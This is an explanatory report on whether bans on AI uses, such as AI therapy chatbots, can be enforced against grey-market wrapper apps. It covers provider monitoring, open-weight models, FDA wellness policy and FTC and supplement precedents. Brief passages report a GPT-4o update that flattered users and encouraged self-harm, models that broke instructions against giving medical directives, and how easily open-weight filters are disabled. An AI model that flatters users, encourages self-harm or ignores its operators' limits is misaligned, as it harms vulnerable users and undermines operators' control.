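# Can restrictions on AI uses be enforced against grey-market consumer apps?

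## How a restricted AI use reaches consumers through an app

Governments and companies can restrict how an AI model (the trained software that produces text or images) is built or released, or they can restrict what products built on it may be used or sold for. Rules of the second kind are deployment-level restrictions, and they do not restrict the model itself. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots as an example of a rule on use. Other such rules forbid apps from diagnosing illness without approval or from undressing real people in photographs.

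A large company with a known address has good reason to obey a restriction on AI use. It is much less clear that the restriction can be enforced against a grey-market app, meaning one sold openly to consumers without the approval, licence or policy compliance that its actual use requires.

In a hypothetical case, a seller working alone launches an app called Calm Coach. The app sends each customer's message to a model rented from a large AI company, adds hidden instructions to answer as a warm and patient coach, and charges a monthly fee. It is a wrapper app, which means that someone else's model provides its main function and the seller supplies the name, instructions and payment page. The store listing promises relaxation and better sleep, but within weeks customers are describing panic attacks to the app and asking it whether to stop their medication. A few have cancelled appointments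 with human therapists.

Whether the seller has broken a rule may depend on the product's intended use, meaning the purpose shown by the seller's claims and conduct. In the United States, it may also depend on the enforcement discretion of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its announced choice not to enforce some rules against low-risk wellness products. Even if Calm Coach has broken a rule, enforcement still requires someone to notice the violation and someone able to act on it.

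### Who can see the use, and who can stop it

The chain begins with the model provider, the company that trains a model and sells access to it or publishes it. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders, with app developers paying for access. The provider receives every message that Calm Coach sends, so in principle it can monitor the use. According to OpenAI's developer page *Your data*, its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and replies, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have that content left out, but they then become responsible for their own users' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a 30-day retention rule at Anthropic for business customers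 of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping the data.

The provider can also cut an app off. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how a classifier rates requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly rate high, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer loses access to the model. OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole app only if the app attaches an identifying code to that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes but doesn't require them, so OpenAI may be unable to tell an app's users apart.

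None of this would necessarily catch Calm Coach. OpenAI's blocks on individual users currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A late-night exchange about panic attacks looks much like the lawful exchanges people have with general chatbots. It becomes unlicensed therapy because of the promise that brought the customer to the app and the way the customer relies on it, and the provider sees little of either. A company has little view of the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon", using a term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues.

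The seller has the fullest view of the app, having written its instructions and advertising, and can read the conversations if the app stores them. The seller could also end the forbidden use quickly by rewriting a few lines. Curl and Rozenshtein would make whoever runs the application responsible for design flaws and foreseeable failures, because that party can most easily avoid the harm. But the seller also makes money from the forbidden use.

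A seller depends on intermediary companies to reach customers. A web host runs the servers and can switch them off, but ordinarily has no reason to read what passes through them. An app store sees the app's name, description and reviews, and can refuse or delist it, as Apple and Google have done with some nudify apps, which make fake nude images of real people. But a reviewer who tries Calm Coach for ten minutes will find a pleasant relaxation coach, and a delisted app can carry on as a website. An advertising platform sees what the seller promises to particular audiences, which may be franker than the store listing. A payment processor sees the merchant's name, the amounts and the refund disputes, and can stop the payments.

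Pressure on these companies has had measurable effects in another online market. "Booters" are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic to knock it offline. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) recount in *Assessing the Aftermath* that PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017. Revenue dropped significantly, and the sellers switched to cryptocurrency. British police later bought Google adverts warning people who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds and kept demand for attacks on British targets flat for six months, while attacks on other countries rose. The effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped.

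The user is at the end of the chain and sees the replies. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that users are often unaware of the instructions that companies along the chain have added to a model. A Calm Coach customer cannot tell which model is answering or whether anyone with clinical training was involved. Customers can complain, but those who like the app have no reason to.

So the provider can see the conversation, the store and the advertising platform can see the claims made about the app, and only the seller can see both. The others could share their information but seldom do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited information sharing among providers, hosts and others in the chain, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes such gaps mostly to commercial confidentiality.

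### Rented models and downloaded models

How much the provider can do depends on how the seller got the model. With API access, the model stays on the provider's machines, and the seller rents it over the internet through an account that the provider can monitor and close. If the provider closes the account, Calm Coach's next message returns an error, and the app stops working until the seller finds a replacement. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, the maker of an AI teddy bear, in this way in 2025.

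An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and use to run the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts a model itself can monitor usage, limit the rate of use, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the company can no longer do any of this for that copy.

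*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing the files, the model would be harder to find, but existing copies would still work and people would keep sharing them. Users can also easily disable any filter that ships with the model. Licence terms do little to prevent prohibited uses either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

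Open weights give a small seller a fallback. A seller who loses one account can try a second account, a rival provider or a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and soothing conversation hardly requires the newest model. Calm Coach might therefore recover from a provider's ban with a few days of work.

The downloaded model still has to run on a computer, however, and a seller of this size will usually rent one. The hosting company can shut the model down, but it sees less of the conversations than the provider did. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to govern AI through cloud companies and other intermediaries, and concludes that such measures are necessary but insufficient.

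### What "enforced" can mean

When a regulator or an app store says it has enforced a ban, four things might be true: the app is gone, the seller has stayed out of the market, fewer people use AI in the forbidden way, and fewer people come to harm. Each can easily happen without the next. Calm Coach could be removed and return three days later as Serene Guide. Its seller could quit for good while the customers move to a competitor or a general chatbot. Use could also fall among people who were doing fine with the app while those in danger continued.

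Published evidence usually covers only removals, which the enforcer has already counted. Re-entry is the return of a removed product or seller under the same or another name, account or supplier. Tracking it takes months of monitoring people who don't want to be recognised. Measuring use requires traffic data from the apps or their intermediaries. Harm is even harder to measure, at least for therapy, because the harm may be that someone never sought treatment.

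Unusually, Vu and colleagues measured all four for booters. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest services, which took half of the working booters offline. Over half of the seized sites came back, within a median of one day. But the returning sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits, and the worldwide volume of attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks at most. In May 2023 the police seized 13 more addresses. All of those booters returned, within a median of two days, and the volume of attacks barely changed.

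Attacks fell temporarily after the seizures even though booters returned, so neither the seizures nor the returns alone are enough to judge whether the operation succeeded. The comparison with AI apps is limited because booters are criminal services, and police in several countries pursued them with arrests as well as seizures. A wellness app with a misleading listing will rarely face that much enforcement.

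### When a seller complies

Why would a seller bother to return, or to break the rule at all? A seller who cares only about money complies when:

gain from violating < chance of being caught × (penalty + lost revenue)

Suppose that letting customers use Calm Coach as a therapist brings in $60,000 a year more than a strictly limited relaxation app would. The seller has a 20 percent chance of being caught during the year and would then pay a $50,000 penalty. Removal of the app would cost another $300,000 in revenue, including revenue from lawful use, because the app would lose its subscribers, reviews and place in search results. The expected cost of violating is 20 percent of $350,000, or $70,000, which exceeds the gain, so the seller complies.

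Now suppose the seller can relaunch within days under a new name, email the old subscribers and buy adverts to find new ones. Lost revenue falls to $20,000, and the expected cost falls to 20 percent of $70,000, or $14,000, so violating the restriction is clearly profitable. To make it unprofitable, a legislature would have to raise the penalty above $280,000, or an agency would have to raise the chance of catching the seller to about 86 percent.

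Curl and Rozenshtein would favour better detection because, they argue, the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. They add that a business may treat a small fine as a running cost. But if the seller is anonymous and nobody can collect the fine, the seller loses only the $20,000 of revenue, and even a seller who is certain of one removal every year will still make a profit. Enforcers would have to take the app down more than three times a year to make violating unprofitable. Curl and Rozenshtein say that ordinary legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within reach of a court.

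The booter studies give mixed evidence on how far re-entry shrinks the lost-revenue term. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined an earlier operation, in which the FBI seized 15 sites in December 2018. One replacement address dated from the previous June and had sat unused until the seizures, so preparing to return was evidently easy. But the 80 to 90 percent fall in visits that Vu and colleagues found four years later suggests that getting a site back is much easier than getting its customers back. An app that buys most of its customers through adverts presumably has less of a name to lose, so it would lose more from an advertising platform's refusal than from changing its name.

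### The case for regulating uses, and the doubt about it

Sellers can easily evade restrictions on AI uses, but some people still prefer these to restrictions on models. Perault (2025) makes the standard argument for this view in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The law holds a murderer liable whatever the weapon, and lawmakers do not write a separate code for making hammers. Perault argues that rules on building models burden start-ups without directly helping fraud victims, while rules on use address the harm directly. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on building models.

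The argument does not depend on that interest, though. Curl and Rozenshtein, who decline to take sides, find that rules close to the use are more precise, because the same capability serves good and bad ends. A model that could not discuss anxiety could not help a nurse, a novelist, or someone who wants to know what a panic attack is with that subject. A ban on unlicensed AI therapy does not affect these users. Agencies that already police particular products can enforce it, often without new powers.

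Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise the main doubt in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which is that rules on use cover far more people and activity than rules on the five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems. Legislators must also guess in advance which uses will matter. They cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business might have needed an impact assessment just to post a job advert on social media.

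Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the most serious risks from the most powerful systems, and accept that some rules on particular uses are warranted. Their worry about foresight has little force against a ban on AI therapy or fake nudes, because a legislator can name the use in a sentence. The worry about numbers is harder to answer, because even a narrow ban needs someone to watch for violations. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that monitoring particular uses may be impractical at scale and may fall to parties without the means or motive to do it well.

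Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether a few intermediaries can police sellers that no agency could pursue one by one. Curl and Rozenshtein call such platforms the last major chokepoint before harm occurs, but they also expect people to move to less regulated services when the large ones tighten their rules. Perault allows that enforcing existing law against AI misuse may take new resources, such as technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. Without those resources, a ban on a use would mostly restrain sellers who were already inclined to comply.

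## The FDA's wellness policy and AI health apps

Calm Coach's seller promises relaxation and better sleep, and in the United States that promise largely determines whether there is any federal rule to enforce. The FDA regulates medical devices and has no special licence for health chatbots. An app is a device only if its seller intends it for a medical purpose, so two apps can run the same model on the same hidden instructions and have very different legal duties.

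### When software is a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a machine or similar article is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can also meet this definition, and its maker must then usually get clearance or approval from the FDA before selling it.

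The seller's intention matters a great deal, but the FDA does not have to take the seller's word for it. Under its regulations, intended use means the objective intent of the people responsible for the product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from what they say, how they designed the product and how they distribute it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two student authors, adds that the seller's knowledge of how customers actually use the product can count too.

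In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device. Software is not a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. A meditation timer easily meets both conditions, so the FDA cannot regulate it as a device.

The FDA relies on enforcement discretion for low-risk wellness products that fall outside the software exclusion, some of which may well be devices. Physical products cannot use that exclusion, as the law firm Covington explains in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), and an app that mentions a disease may fail the second half of that exclusion. In *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document dated January 6, the FDA says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to find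 out whether they are devices or whether they meet the device rules on registration, premarket review, labelling, manufacturing quality and the reporting of injuries.

The guidance does not bind the FDA, and the agency notes that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that the product is safe or effective.

### The tests in the 2026 guidance

To fall under the policy, an app must pass a test of purpose and a test of risk.

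A seller can pass the test of purpose in two ways. The first is to make claims about general health without mentioning any disease. The FDA lists weight management, physical fitness, relaxation or stress management, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep management and sexual function. The second is to mention a disease, but only to say that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" a chronic condition or "may help living well with" one. The link between the habit and the condition must already be accepted by doctors' organisations or in peer-reviewed research. In one of the FDA's examples, an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may help its users in "living well with anxiety". A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" would not pass the test.

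A product fails the risk test if it is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls. The FDA also suggests considering whether it already regulates products of the same type.

The guidance's examples of risky products are sunlamps, implants, skin lasers, electrical stimulators marketed to improve memory, and a fitness test that draws blood. All of these can injure the body directly. The guidance has no example of a product that could harm a distressed user through what it tells them, and no example of a chatbot.

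Much of this was already in the 2019 version. According to the law firm Cooley, in *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the FDA kept the two-part framework and became more flexible about what counts as low risk, especially for wearables. It now accepts that a non-invasive sensor estimating blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation can be a wellness product if the readings serve only wellness purposes. The seller must not offer it as a substitute for an authorised device or use it to guide medical decisions. Numbers that resemble clinical values need validation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual for the FDA to make changes this large without first seeking public comment.

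The FDA disqualifies a product if certain features appear in its "labeling, advertising, user interface, or functionality", which could matter a good deal for chatbots. These features include treatment guidance meant to direct medical management, prompts that recommend a specific clinical action, and references to specific diseases. A chatbot's replies are surely part of its functionality. If Calm Coach advises a customer to halve an antidepressant dose, a strict reader would conclude that it is no longer a wellness product, however its developer describes it in the app store.

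But the passage appears among the rules on body sensors, and its ban on naming diseases is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own example about living well with anxiety. Covington warned that the revision introduced a few ambiguities, and this looks like one of them.

### The same chatbot under two labels

Suppose the seller lists Calm Coach twice, with identical software. In the first listing, the seller promises to help customers manage stress. Based on this listing, the app is not a device, because stress management is on the FDA's list, the listing names no disease, and the app doesn't pierce the skin. The seller can launch it without telling the FDA or running a clinical trial, and has no duty under device law to report harm to customers.

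In the second listing, the seller promises that the app will treat depression. That claim makes the app a device, and neither the exclusion nor the wellness policy covers it. The seller needs FDA authorisation before the first sale and would have to produce evidence that the treatment works. Selling without authorisation is illegal and can lead to seizure, an injunction or civil penalties.

The seller would also be attempting something new. Moen (2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, none of them for a mental-health product built on generative AI, which composes new text or images. Moen writes for a company that sells a mental-health app, but the count matches what the FDA said ten months earlier.

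Calm Coach could also choose a wording between the two, offering relaxation skills which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with" anxiety. That listing would probably attract many of the same customers as an offer of treatment, with almost none of the regulatory burden.

The FDA can consider the app's design as well as its stress-management listing, so the listing does not fully protect the developer. Hidden instructions for the model to take depressed customers through a course of therapy would be good evidence of a medical purpose. But the agency would first have to obtain those instructions, and it has little reason to ask about an app that looks like the ones it has said it will not examine.

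Calm Coach also cannot use the separate exclusion for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about diagnosis or treatment. That exclusion covers only software that advises health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for the advice themselves. In guidance reissued on January 29, the FDA (2026) wrote that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Its summary page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), adds that the agency's existing digital health policies continue to apply to software for patients. The agency offered makers of consumer apps little further help, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer-facing tools among the topics the FDA did not address.

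Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told Fox News that if a product simply provides information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). Makary said the agency would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. So a chatbot that advises patients may meet the legal definition of a device while the FDA has no plans to treat it as one.

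### What the models produce whatever the label

A seller could try to keep an app from acting as a medical device by instructing the model not to give device-like output. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether that works. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and, because the tool had no FDA authorisation, not to give specific directives about diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. They asked for advice about preventive care and about five emergencies: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 emergency answers per model.

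Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer before replacing it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52 percent of Llama-3's broke the rules. The researchers repeated the test with 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance, and the overall rates did not change. They had also prepared a plea from a "desperate intern" to draw out forbidden advice, but mostly did not need it.

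All the advice was clinically appropriate. Some of it suited only a trained clinician, such as inserting an intravenous line, but much of it was what any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an overdose. A model that followed the instruction would have been less useful to someone whose friend had stopped breathing. The experiment therefore measures how far the models strayed from a legal category, and provides little evidence about whether they were dangerous.

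The study also has limits as evidence about consumer apps. The models date from 2024, the criteria were those for software used by clinicians, and the researchers tried only two styles of instruction. They did not test a long conversation about low mood, which is closer to what Calm Coach does. Still, most sellers of wrapper apps would write little more than a few lines of instructions, and in this test such instructions did not control what the model did.

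There is a similar gap with skin apps, which use an older kind of AI. In a 2024 review in *JAMA Dermatology*, Wongvibulsin and colleagues examined 41 mobile apps with AI features for skin conditions and found that many lacked published evidence and input from dermatologists. Apps that check moles for cancer were on sale even though their legal position is clearer than a chatbot's. The FDA treats an ordinary photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, and software that analyses medical images cannot use the decision-support exclusion.

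### The WHOOP letter

In *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), a warning letter dated July 14, the FDA challenged a feature offered by WHOOP, a Boston company that sells fitness bands by subscription. The feature, Blood Pressure Insights, gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP had no authorisation for it and argued that it needed none because the feature was for wellness.

The FDA rejected this on several grounds. It wrote that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the design showed a medical purpose even if the marketing did not. The feature displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and the company advertised "medical-grade" insights. The agency found that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh what the product was built to do, and cited people who were using it to monitor their hypertension.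 It also found that the feature was not low-risk, because a falsely low reading might lead someone to put off treatment and suffer a stroke.

WHOOP announced in August that it would not disable the blood-pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The FDA's updated wellness guidance, issued the following January, gave an example of an acceptable product, a wrist-worn wearable that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, provided that the maker has validated the blood-pressure values. The FDA closed the case in June 2026. In its closeout letter, also titled *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), it cited the updated guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. It said it would not enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", but did not describe the modifications.

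Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop* describes the January guidance as a reversal. That is mostly right, though the warning letter did get WHOOP to change something. The length of the dispute is more worrying for enforcement. It lasted eleven months after the warning and ended partly because the policy had changed, even though WHOOP has a known address and its executives had attended two meetings with the agency before the letter arrived.

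The letter is still useful for showing how the FDA can infer intent from a product's design and its customers' behaviour. But its reasoning fits a chatbot less well, because a conversation about a bad week at work lacks the obvious medical meaning of a blood-pressure reading, even when the user is depressed.

### The advisory committee and what followed

On November 6, 2025, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools; the committee was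 to discuss products whose makers already acknowledged that they were medical.

The main example in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) is a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. The committee saw real benefits, especially earlier access to therapy in rural areas. It wanted a health professional to examine patients before prescribing the chatbot and to agree a plan with them in case they got worse. Members were more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. When the FDA asked about selling it over the counter, they called for long, high-quality trials by independent investigators.

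Public speakers had the sharper exchanges about wellness apps. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app called Ash for stress and relationship problems, argued that such products can stay low-risk under the existing guidance. When a committee member asked how users would tell wellness from medicine, Hull pointed to repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, called the FDA's distinction flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, and doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that customers use differently from how companies market them.

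Zuckerman's point is stronger in Calm Coach's case. Customers can learn the seller's intentions from a notice at sign-up, but the notice has no effect on what they type three weeks later.

The FDA has since moved slowly. In January 2026 it began taking expressions of interest for TEMPO, a pilot programme for digital health devices that covers conditions including depression and anxiety. Moen notes that TEMPO accepts only devices meant for use alongside clinician-supervised treatment, which would rule out an app like Calm Coach. The agency also lists a guidance document on clinical evidence for digital mental-health treatments among the drafts it is working on, but gives no date.

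In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments on assessing risk, reviewing products before sale and monitoring them afterwards. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that patients, providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments. The FDA's paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Those criteria would suit chatbots better than questions about lasers do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported the idea but asked the FDA to confirm that it covers only products that meet the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, an app with a carefully worded wellness label would remain outside the new scheme too.

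Students at the Petrie-Flom Center wrote in May 2026 that the FDA does not regulate consumer chatbots already on sale. Makary's remarks in January suggest that the agency chose not to.

### Pursuing the claim instead of the device

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against health apps, without deciding whether they are devices, because it polices deceptive advertising. A health claim without adequate evidence can be deceptive. In February 2015 the FTC announced cases against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, which claimed to assess the risk of melanoma from a phone photograph. MelApp's seller agreed to pay $17,963, and Mole Detective's original developer agreed to pay $3,930. In December 2016 the FTC settled with Aura Labs, whose Instant Blood Pressure app claimed to measure blood pressure with a phone alone. The FTC suspended the judgment of nearly $600,000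 because the defendants could not pay.

These cases suited the FTC well because each seller had made a specific promise that a doctor could check with a blood-pressure cuff or a biopsy. The FTC could name the companies and the people behind them, and bar them from making such claims again without scientific evidence. But having to pay a few thousand dollars would do little to deter a seller who expects to earn $60,000 a year from a forbidden use, and a suspended judgment would do even less.

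The method also works only when the seller has made a claim. The FTC can test whether an app "treats depression," but "helps you unwind after a long day" is hardly worth testing and may be true. A seller who words a listing to avoid FDA oversight will therefore often avoid FTC action too.

### Scarce effort and careful wording

The FDA's defenders can fairly argue that it has to prioritize, because reviewing every sleep tracker and breathing exercise in the app stores would leave less time for insulin pumps. Even Zuckerman, who wants stricter rules, told the committee that the agency was understaffed. Gonzalez and Newberger quote Makary presenting the January guidances as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Congress, not the FDA, decided in 2016 to exempt software that has nothing to do with disease from the agency's review.

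Critics object that the policy rewards sellers for wording their claims carefully. Writers for the Petrie-Flom Center raise this objection about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to explain test results and medical concepts using records that customers upload. OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The writers reply that people will obviously use it to diagnose themselves, and that failing to build in safeguards against this is a design choice and therefore evidence of intent. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* similarly argues that language models with therapy-like functions should count as medical devices.

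Taken literally, the argument about safeguards is too broad. People use every general chatbot to diagnose themselves, and search engines too, so the FDA would have to regulate them all if foreseeable use counted as intended use. A rule against device-like answers would also be difficult in practice, since both models that Weissman and colleagues tested would have broken it, even when instructed to comply.

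A narrower version of the objection still holds. The FDA could look for evidence of what a particular seller intends its app to do, such as instructions that set out a course of therapy, adverts aimed at people searching for help with depression, or replies to reviews that thank customers for quitting their therapist. It used this kind of evidence against WHOOP. It could also add to the risk test a question about open-ended conversation with people in distress. Neither step would require inspecting every meditation app, so limited resources are a weak reason not to take them.

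Even then, the easiest way for a small seller to comply would be to edit the listing. Someone who receives a warning letter over the words "treats depression" can delete them in a minute and keep the model, the instructions and the subscribers. State bans on AI therapy are partly meant to forbid the service itself, whatever its label. Makers of dietary supplements have been selling under similar rules about permitted and forbidden wording since 1994.

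## What dietary supplements show about policing claims

Dietary supplements include vitamins, minerals, herbs and amino acids. Since 1994, American companies have been able to sell them without FDA approval, provided they avoid certain claims. The supplement market is probably the longest-documented case of a health market that sellers enter freely and regulators police afterwards. Researchers have also repeatedly bought and tested products that the FDA had already acted against.

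### The rules Congress set in 1994

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 classed supplements as a kind of food. According to a 2025 notice from the health department's inspector general, *Audit of the Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Dietary Supplements*, the FDA can inspect factories, investigate complaints and review injury reports, but it cannot approve a supplement before it goes on sale.

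The main check before sale applies to ingredients that were not on the market before the Act. A company must generally notify the FDA 75 days before selling such an ingredient and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. The FDA's final guidance on these notices suggests 25 years of documented use as a benchmark for a history of safety (Daniells, 2026, *NDI notifications*). The FDA does not approve the ingredient, even after receiving a notice.

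Sellers may make structure/function claims, which describe how an ingredient affects the normal structure or working of the body. A seller can say its capsule helps maintain cholesterol that is already normal. Saying the capsule lowers high cholesterol is a disease claim, which makes the capsule an unapproved drug because of its intended use. The seller must have evidence for a structure/function claim, but it keeps that evidence in its own files and need not tell the FDA about the claim until 30 days after the product goes on sale.

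It must also print a disclaimer that says the FDA has not evaluated the claim and ends with "This product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease" (Daily Intake, a food-law blog, 2025).

The FDA has to prove in court that a supplement is unsafe, usually by showing that it poses a significant or unreasonable risk to people who take it as directed. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that its product is safe before selling it.

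A supplement company that wants to attract anxious customers can write "supports a calm mood", much as Calm Coach's seller writes "helps you manage stress". The rules for supplements are stricter, since they require a disclaimer and the FDA's wellness policy doesn't.

### A large market and few inspectors

According to NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026), the supplement market has grown from 4,000 products in 1994 to an estimated 100,000. Rep. Dexter's office puts annual sales at more than $50 billion, up from $4 billion. Both sets of figures come from politicians who want tighter rules, and the product count can only be an estimate because companies don't have to register products with the FDA. Growth alone isn't evidence that the Act failed, because many of these products are presumably ordinary vitamins from companies that obey the law.

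The FDA's capacity has not grown to match. NutraIngredients' *Is FDA exploring how to leverage third-party audit information for cGMP compliance?* (2025) reports that Cara Welch, who directs the agency's supplement office, said it averaged 500 to 600 factory inspections a year and was "probably about tapped out". The agency seems to have inspected more factories since. ConsumerLab.com's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026) gives results for 800 factories in fiscal year 2025, from records the company obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Inspectors cited 49.1 percent of them for breaking manufacturing rules. The rate among American factories was 47.6 percent, down from 61.5 percent ten years earlier, though the FDA inspected different sets of factories in the two years.

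Those inspections mainly check whether a capsule contains what it should, and reveal little about whether the advertising is true. Adding inspectors will be slow, because GAO, Congress's auditor, estimates that a new one may need two to three years of training. In March 2025 the health department proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs.

### The disclaimer

An FDA regulation requires companies to repeat the disclaimer on every label panel that carries a structure/function claim. In a December 2025 letter to the industry, the FDA admitted that it had "rarely, if ever, enforced this requirement". It announced enforcement discretion and said it would probably propose removing the rule. In May 2026 the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, petitioned for a faster way to make the same change, which would leave one boxed disclaimer per label and a cross-reference from each claim.

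Consumers may not lose much. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the research for *Health Affairs* in 2015 and concluded that the disclaimers did not reliably communicate what Congress intended. Some sellers leave them out anyway. In 2021 Lai and colleagues examined 105 weight-loss products on 51 websites, all marketed as containing the stimulant herb ephedra or something like it. Sellers frequently omitted the disclaimer and clear information about side effects and interactions, according to a summary of the study in the review *Safety and effectiveness of diet and detox teas for weight loss*.

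This is a reason to doubt that a notice at sign-up would make a chatbot safe, especially since users would see the notice before the chatbot made any claims, whereas the supplement disclaimer appears beside the claim it qualifies.

### Evidence for the claim

The FTC also requires supplement advertisers to have adequate evidence for their claims, which is known as substantiation. Under its 2022 guidance, the agency generally expects randomised controlled trials in people for claims about health benefits. A company needs evidence whether it advertises a sharper memory or a treatment for dementia, so the FTC does not need to decide whether a phrase counts as a disease claim.

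In April 2023 the FTC sent notices to almost 700 companies that market supplements and other health products. The notices described practices that the FTC had found unlawful in earlier cases, such as promising health benefits without evidence, but did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. After receiving a notice, a company could no longer claim not to know that these practices were unlawful, and could face civil penalties of up to $50,120 per violation. The FTC could expose these companies to penalties in this way only because it knew where to send the notices.

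The FTC has continued to bring cases. In the first half of 2026 it sued Amare Global, a company that sells through a network of recruits, and its principals. According to NutraIngredients, the FTC alleges that the company falsely claimed that its supplements, including some for children, could treat or cure depression, anxiety and ADHD. As with the melanoma apps, the FTC had a specific medical claim to challenge and a defendant it could find.

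### What researchers bought after the FDA acted

Pieter Cohen, a physician at Harvard Medical School, has led several studies of supplements that the FDA had already flagged. One, published in *JAMA* in 2014, covered 274 supplements that companies had recalled between 2009 and 2012 because they contained drugs. In the summer of 2013 the researchers looked for products still on sale under the same name, from the same manufacturer and distributor. They bought and analysed 27, on average 34 months after the recall. Eighteen still contained a drug, and 63 percent of the 27 contained the same one that the FDA had found (Long, 2014, *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements*).

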